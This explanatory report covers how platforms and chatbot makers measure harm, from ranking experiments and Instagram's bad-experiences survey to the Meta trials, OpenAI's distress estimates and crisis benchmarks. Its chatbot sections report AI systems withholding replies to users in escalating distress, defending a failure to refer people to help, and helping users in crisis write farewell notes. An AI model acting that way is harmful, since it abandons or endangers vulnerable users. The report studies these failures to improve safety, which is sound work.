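These gains are real but fairly narrow. Kuaishou and Facebook trained their models to predict answers to a question, then judged them partly by answers to the same question, so an improvement was likely. The falls in reports and dislikes are better evidence, because people report and dislike content without being asked. All four results come from the platforms' own staff, who have more reason to publish successes than failures. The experiments also measured nothing outside the app, such as how people slept or felt the next day.

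### Why general well-being barely moved

When platforms have asked users about their lives in general, they have usually found that changes to ranking have little or no effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that such changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

Facebook's best-known attempt came in 2018, when it changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions" between people. It surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had the recent changes with a holdout group that had gone six months without them, and found no difference in general well-being. A holdout test the same year found a 0.5% increase in the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction with the product.

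The effect may have been small, since most people's well-being probably depends far more on their health, work and family than on the order of posts in a feed. But a survey of 100,000 people can't show that the effect was zero. With half the people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.018 standard deviations. With only 5% in the holdout group, the shift would have to be 0.041 for the same chance of detection. Even a shift of 0.018 would matter on a large platform. If a platform had a billion users and half were satisfied with their lives, a shift of that size would change whether about 7 million people were satisfied.

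The question may also have been too broad to detect a change. Someone who stops receiving insults may be glad but still give the same answer about their life as a whole. When Instagram hid like counts in a test, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being didn't change.

An average can also hide losses among a small group of users. If 5% of users lose 0.2 standard deviations of well-being and the rest gain 0.01, the average hardly moves. Workshop participants disagreed about how common this is. Several platforms often saw large differences between countries, age groups, and frequent and occasional users, while others thought that most changes affected everyone in roughly the same proportion. YouTube has tried to account for such differences with a change designed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it.

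Finally, some effects reach both groups or neither. If publishers write angrier posts because the new ranking rewards anger, people in the holdout group read those posts too, so the comparison misses the harm even if it is large. A bigger survey would help detect a small effect, but solving this problem would require comparing whole towns.

### Narrow questions and broad ones

One platform at a workshop said that "a narrow scope works". Platforms could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it much harder to improve general well-being.

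A survey can detect the same improvement with far fewer people if it asks about a specific experience rather than overall well-being. Suppose a change lowers the share of teenagers who get unwanted messages from 10% to 9%. By the formula for survey sizes, a team needs about 13,500 people per group to detect this. If the messages lower each affected teenager's well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, the change raises average well-being by 0.002 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 3.9 million people per group.

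A team should therefore decide on individual changes using narrow questions, like Instagram's about particular bad experiences. The answers to one narrow question can improve while something else gets worse. Asking several at once helps, and a recent experiment shows how.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings without the platforms' cooperation. They recruited 9,386 people to install a browser extension that rearranged, replaced or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. One ranking added news from credible sources, and another raised posts that showed compassion or curiosity and lowered insulting ones.

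Across all five ranking algorithms combined, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* compares that 1.5-point drop with a long-term rise of about 0.6 points a year in the United States. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes a day.

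But people's reported experience of the platforms got worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. If the team had measured only polarisation, it would have called the experiment a clear success. The team suggests that experience worsened because it hadn't tested the rankings enough with users, or because news about the other side is unpleasant to read even when it reduces hostility.

The researchers found no effect on well-being. The experiment was only just large enough to detect the change in polarisation, so it could easily have missed a change in well-being of the same size. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones and gave creators no reason to change what they posted. That is plausible, but the unpleasant effects might grow too.

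### Sleep reminders that increased night-time use

In spring 2022, the platform that Luo and colleagues studied asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling people that it was late and they should go to bed. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the ranking software added a fixed bonus to these videos' scores for a random 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a reminder had appeared in the user's feed.

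The researchers followed 200,000 users, half of them from the group with the bonus. In that group, 18.5% got at least one reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign week, the bonus group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, after the bonus had ended, its night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

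Night-time use rose by an estimated 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the bonus. Their actual percentage increase was probably smaller, because the researchers divided by the average for all users, many of whom never open the app at night.

Luo and colleagues think that the software, which was designed to increase viewing, learned from the campaign. Before the campaign, the feed rarely showed some users celebrity videos, so the software had little data on whether they liked them. The reminders were in effect an experiment that supplied this data, and the software then recommended more of what fans of celebrity videos tend to watch, such as games and anime.

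Several checks support the basic result. There was no effect among people who never opened the app at night, or on live broadcasts, which the bonus didn't cover. The explanation is less certain. The changes in the feed may have been too small to account for a rise of nearly 15% in night-time use. Games, for example, rose only from 3.9% of recommended videos to about 4.1%. The celebrities may also have acted as advertisements for the kind of video they usually appear in. Luo and colleagues consider this possibility but favour learning by the software as the explanation, because the mix of recommended videos changed and did not change back.

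Nobody measured sleep, so a few people may have taken the advice and slept better. For the platform's purposes, though, the reminder backfired, and a count of how many people saw it would have suggested that it had worked. A platform that tries something similar could keep responses to the reminders out of the data that train its ranking software. It should also keep a control group for months afterwards, since this campaign lasted only about a week and its effects lasted at least eight weeks.

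### Is it enough to measure whether people come back?

Many platforms treat retention, or how reliably people return, as the sign that a product is good for its users. This idea has some merit, because a misleading headline can win a click but may put people off the app, which would eventually lower retention. YouTube's recovery after three months and Facebook's two-year test both fit this idea.

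For *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864, and found that people often carry on with something after realising that they don't want it. Ordinary logs record this as interest. When a video platform relabelled such clicks as weaker evidence of interest, or as evidence against it, the share of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67%.

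Bakhshi and colleagues' data suggest that the link is much weaker in general. They tried to predict whether people would return the next day, first from behaviour and background data alone and then with one survey answer added.

| Survey answer added | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| Does it match your interests? | 78.2% |
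| Will you return for more like this? | 83.0% |

Knowing whether someone thought a video was worth their time didn't help to predict whether they would return. The question about returning did help, and it also concerned a single video, so the first result probably isn't due to one video being too small a part of someone's day to matter. People can evidently predict their own habits, but those habits are a poor guide to whether they think their time was well spent. The study covers only the next day, so finding videos worthwhile could still be linked to returning over months or years.

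This is to be expected if people sometimes return against their better judgement. If temptation affects what people choose, as Anwar and colleagues assume, opening the app is as ambiguous as clicking on a video. Zou and colleagues also point out that people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no good alternative.

The sleep campaign is an extreme case. Its stated purpose was to reduce late-night use, but it raised use for weeks, so a platform that judged it by retention would have kept it.

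Retention is therefore a reasonable check for some harms and a misleading one for others. To tell which, a designer can ask whether the harm would lead people to use the product less. Spam and clickbait probably drive people away in the end. Lost sleep doesn't, at least not soon, because people spend those hours in the app. Loneliness could increase or decrease use. When a harm increases use, the team needs a separate measure, because retention will likely look good even if users are being harmed.

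### Recommending only what is likely to help

A more direct approach is to estimate whether a recommendation will leave someone better off, and to make no recommendation if it probably won't. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies this to recommending places to go, such as restaurants and museums. Popular apps may recommend a well-rated restaurant across town without considering whether the meal is worth the drive.

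They test two rules. The first allows a suggestion only if the chance that its benefit exceeds the cost of getting there is high enough. The second allows it only if the expected regret, meaning how much better the best available option would have been, is below a limit. If no suggestion passes, the app suggests nothing and people choose for themselves.

The test was a simulation with 250 artificial travellers over 60 days. "Harmed" in the table means worse off than with no recommender.

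| Recommender | Average benefit per trip | Travellers harmed | Suggestions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | – | 100% |
| Ordinary | 0.089 | 39.7% | 33% |
| Regret rule | 0.242 | 31.3% | 45% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 27.8% | 41% |

The ordinary recommender helped on average, but it harmed almost as many people as it helped. The regret rule closed about half the gap between the ordinary recommender and one with access to everyone's preferences. Stricter limits eventually made things worse, because the app withheld good suggestions along with bad ones.

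A video feed could follow the same principle by pausing when no candidate video seems worth the viewer's time, but it would have much less information. The simulated app received a satisfaction score after every outing it recommended, and the score took the cost of the trip into account. A feed gets a click or a quick rating, usually long before the viewer feels the effects of lost sleep the next morning. The platform also doesn't know what the viewer would do instead, and pausing helps only if that activity is better than watching another video. A platform could find out more by ending the feed early on randomly chosen nights for a group of volunteers, then asking them the next day what they did with the time and how they slept.

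## What does monitoring for harm show that usage data do not?

Monitoring for harm can show why people did the things that usage logs record. In a 2021 Instagram survey about bad experiences, users said they most often responded by blocking or muting an account, and next most often by closing Instagram. When someone closes Instagram, a log shows only that the session ended. If the person comes back an hour later, the log shows two sessions, which looks like success to a company that wants more sessions. According to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*, Instagram's top data scientist testified that the company's goal was more sessions by teenagers rather than more time in the app, though he admitted that time had been rising too.

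Chatbot logs have the same weakness. Judged by length alone, three hours of messages from someone in despair look much like three hours from someone planning a holiday.

### How Instagram measured bad experiences

The survey's slides entered the court record in January 2024 as an exhibit in New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit against Meta, Instagram's owner. Staff called the survey BEEF, after their Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. They already had interviews, user reports, app-store reviews and social media comments, but these sources were hard to compare because information was collected and weighted differently in each. Staff used them all to list the problems people had, then asked a random sample of users about the top 22.

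The 22 problems ranged from bullying and unwanted sexual advances to crashes and too many ads. Each respondent answered questions about five of them, chosen at random, saying whether each had happened in the last seven days, earlier, or not at all. Respondents who had experienced any of the five then reported, for one of those problems, where on Instagram it happened, how often, how they felt, how long the feeling lasted and what they did about it.

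Asking each person about five problems instead of 22 saves them time but requires more respondents. If every problem is equally likely to be selected, each question goes to 23% of respondents. The team chose a sample large enough to detect a one-percentage-point difference between users of the current product and a holdout group that had not received the latest changes. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9%, as in the earlier example of unwanted messages, takes about 13,500 answers per group, so this design would need about 59,000 respondents per group.

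The comparison found two improvements and one decline. Users of the current product were less likely to have been bothered by violent or disturbing images and less likely to have had trouble posting, but more likely to be concerned about how Instagram might use their data. These results held up when the team corrected for testing many questions at once.

The design had one serious gap, which was that the survey asked only users of the current product, not the holdout group, about problems that no team in the relevant part of the company was working on. Instagram could therefore check whether its teams were making progress on the problems they had taken on, but not whether their work had made a neglected problem worse. Neglected problems are the ones an optimiser is most likely to worsen, so it would have been worth asking the holdout group about at least a few of them.

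### What the answers showed

In the previous week, 51.6% of respondents had encountered at least one of the five problems. The rate was much lower among older users.

| Age | Met at least one of five problems in the past week |
|---|---|
| 13–15 | 54.1% |
| 16–17 | 57.3% |
| 18–21 | 55.7% |
| 45 and over | 31.2% |

The survey asked for people's age last, so these rates cover only the 67.5% of respondents who finished it.

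The overall figure overstates how many people were seriously harmed, because it counts someone whose only problem was a frozen app the same as someone who received threats. It also understates how many people had any problem, because nobody answered questions about all 22 kinds. If the problems were equally common and independent of one another, a rate of 51.6% for five would imply 96% for all 22. The true rate is probably below 96%, because people who have one problem are more likely to have others.

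The answers about specific problems are more useful. Among users aged 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts. In the same age group, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls had been targets of bullying. Some problems varied much more with age than others. Among users aged 22 to 26, 31.1% had seen someone bully another person, compared with 10.6% of those aged 45 and over, but the rates for seeing drug sales differed by only about two percentage points across all age groups.

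The follow-up questions also helped show what to change. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6% said it happened in direct messages, and 93.8% said they didn't know the sender. These answers give a team good reason to restrict messages from strangers. A question about life satisfaction could have shown that some teenagers were unhappy, but not that the message settings were something to change.

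The team also multiplied each problem's rate by how often it happened to the people affected. Seeing too many ads ranked first and seeing bullying ranked second. This score is a poor guide to harm because it gives an ad the same weight as an insult. The questions about how people felt, and for how long, could have helped correct for that.

### Why a count of posts can look so different

Platforms also measure harmful content by its prevalence, the share of viewed content that breaks the platform's rules. Prevalence can be tiny even when a large share of users accurately report bad experiences.

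Suppose one in every 2,000 posts that people see breaks the rules on bullying, a prevalence of 0.05%. If every user sees 1,000 posts a week, that averages one bullying post per user every two weeks. If these posts reach people at random, 39% of users see at least one in a given week. If they all go to 2% of users, each of those users sees 25 a week and nobody else sees any. Prevalence is 0.05% in both cases, so it can't show how many people a problem affects.

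The survey also covers experiences that a count of posts misses. Most of the unwanted advances happened in private messages, which the count leaves out. Many bad experiences also break no rule. The survey's question about bullying included being left out, which a moderator can't find by reading posts because nobody posted anything to the person who was excluded.

For some harms, reviewing posts works better than relying on users' reports. People who believe a false story won't report having seen anything false, and people who dislike a true story may report it as misleading. A platform that wants to know how much misinformation its users see should have fact-checkers examine a random sample of posts.

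Meta objects that the survey recorded what people said about their experiences and wasn't a review of the posts themselves. Self-reports do have problems. People disagree about what is bullying and what is a joke, they may report an insult from last month as if it happened in the past week, and those who choose to answer may have had worse experiences than those who don't. Instagram's team weighted the answers, which probably corrected for some but not all of this last difference.

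These problems matter more for questions about facts, such as whether a post was misleading, than for questions about people's own experience. When someone says that other people's posts made them feel worse about themselves, the team wants to measure that feeling and could not check it by reviewing the posts. Similarly, only the recipient can say whether an advance was unwanted.

Comparing against the holdout group also removes some of the error in people's answers. Suppose people in both groups overstate bullying by half. A true fall from 10% to 9% would then show up as a fall from 15% to 13.5%, so the team would still see an improvement. The comparison fails if the product changes how people answer. For example, a new privacy notice could make more people worry about their data even if Instagram used it as before, so the decline in the privacy results doesn't prove that privacy got worse.

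Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, reports that Meta's lawyers said the company catches and removes an estimated 99% of content that violates its standards. That figure could be accurate without contradicting the survey, because it covers only content that breaks the rules and doesn't show how many people saw a post before Meta removed it.

### What the 2026 trials established

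Several cases against Meta went to trial in 2026, including one in Tennessee and two in New Mexico that are easy to confuse.

| Case | Main subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, spring | Safety of young people on Instagram and Facebook | Jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March |
| Tennessee, summer | Whether Meta hid harm to teenagers' mental health | Settlement in August |
| New Mexico, autumn | What Facebook told users about privacy and content moderation | Judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in October |

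The survey was an exhibit in New Mexico's spring case. MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta had misrepresented the safety of its platforms and exposed young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm. The verdict doesn't show that the 51.6% or any other figure in the survey is accurate, because a jury can decide that a company misled the public without judging the accuracy of each of its internal studies.

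In Tennessee, Meta's research was central to the state's argument. The attorney general told the jury that employees had learned of harms through a systematic research programme but the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. The state then settled, and a settlement doesn't establish whether the claims were true. Hall (2026), in *Internal Meta documents were at the center*, describes a record settlement for Tennessee with new safety rules. Schuettler reports that the wider August settlement, which covered nearly every state and territory except New Mexico and Florida, included $18 billion and stronger child-safety measures.

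The autumn case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz, and has little to do with the survey. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports 43,899,720 violations. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, Meta would have owed about $219 billion, but the judge reduced the total to $25 billion, which grows by 15% a year until Meta pays. Meta says it will appeal, which Schuettler notes could reduce the number of violations.

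The two reports differ on content moderation. Hendricks lists misinformation and hate speech among the subjects Meta misled users about, while Schuettler reports that jurors rejected the claim that Facebook lied about removing harmful content. So it would be a mistake to cite the $25 billion as a finding that Meta's moderation figures were false.

These cases may discourage companies from running good surveys, because a company that measures harm creates evidence that it knew about the harm. But a company can't safely rely on ignorance as a defence either. A former Facebook safety executive testified that Meta's definition of "problematic use" was deficient and lacked data, according to Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*. Meta faced criticism in the same trial both for what its research had found and for what it hadn't measured. A legal duty to measure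 certain harms would weaken the incentive to avoid measuring them, because competitors would have to measure them too.

### How many chatbot users are in distress?

Chatbot companies have an advantage over Instagram because their users often describe their distress in writing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often this happens. The company wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, had outside clinicians review them, and used automated systems to look for conversations that matched them.

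| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The two columns differ much as experience and prevalence do on Instagram. One message in 2,000 sounds rarer than one user in 670, even though the message count includes implicit signs and the user count doesn't.

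On a service with 800 million weekly users, even 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) used the same data to estimate more than a million people, so the 2025 figures were still the basis for public discussion almost a year later.

OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It also asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in difficult conversations were acceptable, and they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Because experts disagree about what a good reply is, an automated score for replies can't be much more reliable than their judgments.

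### What false alarms mean when a condition is rare

Most alarms about a rare condition are false, even if the detector is good. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in crisis, and a detector flags 90% of users in crisis (a sensitivity of 90%) and 1% of everyone else (a specificity of 99%). Among a million users, 1,000 are in crisis and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

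Reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct alarms far more than making the detector more sensitive would. Even if the detector caught every crisis, that share would rise only to 9%.

| Specificity | False alarms per million users | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,990 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 47% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 90% |

False alarms also distort estimates of how common distress is. A company that counted every alarm as a real case would conclude that 1.09% of users were in crisis, 11 times the true rate. It can subtract the false alarms it expects, but a small error in the expected number can make the estimate much too high or too low. If the company believes that the detector wrongly flags 1% of people who aren't in crisis and the true figure is 1.05%, its corrected estimate will be 0.16% instead of 0.10%. OpenAI is therefore right to be cautious about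 its own figures, and a small change in the estimate from one year to the next could easily come from the detector instead of from users.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on the response to an alarm. At that rate, there are 11 false alarms for every correct one, so a response is worthwhile if it does more than 11 times as much good for a person in crisis as it does harm to someone who isn't. Showing a helpline number easily passes this test because it does very little harm to someone who doesn't need it, but sending the police to that person's home may not pass.

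A second check makes stronger responses possible. Suppose trained staff read every flagged conversation, confirm 90% of the real crises and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. They pass on 810 real crises and about 500 false alarms, so 62% of the cases they pass on are real. But the two stages together miss 190 of the 1,000 people in crisis, and staff have read private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who weren't in crisis. At ten minutes per review, this takes about 1,800 hours of staff time per million users.

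### Recognising distress without acting on it

A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still reply inadequately. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article, reports on research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test from the company Scale AI, gives detailed figures for this pattern.

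Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a language model drafted a checklist of what a good reply should do, and a clinician revised it. Three language models graded the replies of 25 chatbots, and their majority verdicts agreed well with clinicians' grades on a sample of 75 conversations.

| What the reply should do | Median chatbot | Best chatbot |
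|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Direct the person to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Chatbots did best where they could succeed by leaving something out. Even when they met every criterion for recognising the crisis, they missed at least one recommended step for directing the person to help 35.3% of the time. For the best chatbot, the figure was 15.9%.

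Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete responses that make up that 35.3% and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help during the conversation. If the sample is typical, chatbots offered no route at all in about 2% of the crises they recognised, and no route in their final reply in about 6%. The usual failure was advice that was too general or left something out, such as the specific service a clinician thought the person needed.

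Better detection wouldn't fix most of this. The researchers showed chatbots pairs of replies, one of which met a criterion that the chatbot's own reply had failed. In most cases, the chatbot could identify that reply when shown the criterion's wording, but didn't prefer it without the wording. When explaining a preference about directing people to help, chatbots defended not doing so 39.4% of the time. They may sometimes be right, since a list of phone numbers can feel dismissive. But a developer has to decide what a good response is before a more accurate detector will help much.

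One chatbot's safety filter shows how a signal can trigger the wrong action. The chatbot gave no reply in 34.2% of conversations in which the user's distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that counts only harmful replies would count every missing reply as a success.

Counting how often replies mention a helpline would also be misleading. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes an evaluation by Transluce, a nonprofit that ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies urged the user to get support but also supplied the harmful material, and a team that measured only helpline mentions would count these as good.

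All of this evidence comes from simulations, so it can't show what happens to real people afterwards. Longer replies also scored higher on DistressBench, partly because they had room to satisfy more criteria, but a person in crisis may not read 700 words. The chatbots did worse in conversations with several turns than in single exchanges, although the researchers couldn't tell why. OpenAI calls it a long-term challenge to recognise risk that becomes clear only over time, because the signs can be subtle and spread across many messages.

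### Passing the signal to someone who can help

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide. She had told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts in her own words, but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, so the people who could have gone to see her didn't know.

OpenAI has since tried to connect the two. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May 2026, that works as follows:

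1. An adult user names another adult, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the situation. OpenAI aims to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message giving the general reason and encouraging them to check in.

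The message to the trusted contact includes no details of the chat, which protects the user's privacy but gives the contact little idea how urgent the situation is. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the feature isn't an emergency service or crisis response system.

The feature uses both remedies for false alarms, as people review the alarms and the response is fairly mild. Its main weakness is probably enrolment. NPR reported that setup may be hard for someone in crisis, who has to find the setting, choose a person and wait for them to accept. Someone who has told nobody about their thoughts may also find it hard to send an invitation that hints at them.

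Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of users have a trusted contact and that people in crisis are as likely to have one as anyone else. Of 1,000 people in crisis, 20 have a contact. If the detector and the reviewers each catch 90% of real crises, 16 contacts get a message. A detector that caught 99% would increase that to 18, while enrolling 10% of users would increase it to 81. OpenAI could therefore probably help more people by inviting everyone to choose a contact when they open an account, while most are well, than by building a better detector.

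### Who has to act?

Instagram's survey and the chatbot detectors have the same limitation. Measuring harm helps only if someone is able to act on the results and has a duty to do so, and in both cases the measurement was further advanced than the arrangements for using it.

Instagram's staff were able to act because the company controls who can message teenagers, but the slides show little sign that anyone was required to. The next steps listed were to share the findings with the relevant teams in one-to-one and small-group meetings, review newer research and prepare a second survey. Those are reasonable steps for a researcher, but a team could attend every meeting and change nothing. A stronger plan would set a limit in advance. For example, if the share of users aged 13 to 15 who receive unwanted advances rises by one percentage point after a product change, compared with the holdout group,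 the team responsible withdraws the change unless a named executive explains in writing why it should stay.

A chatbot's ability to help is often limited. It can recommend a helpline but can't make anyone call, and a trusted contact may be asleep or 500 miles away. New York and California now require operators of companion chatbots to refer people in crisis, but a referral meets that requirement whether or not the person gets help. An operator would have to follow up with some of these people, with their consent, to find out whether they got help, or work with a crisis service that can count how many callers came from a chatbot.

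The deadline for acting should depend on how fast the harm happens. Instagram finished collecting answers in early July 2021 and began its main analysis about two months later, on 7 September. That delay is tolerable for deciding whether a product change has made bullying slightly more common, but it is far too long when someone is in immediate danger.
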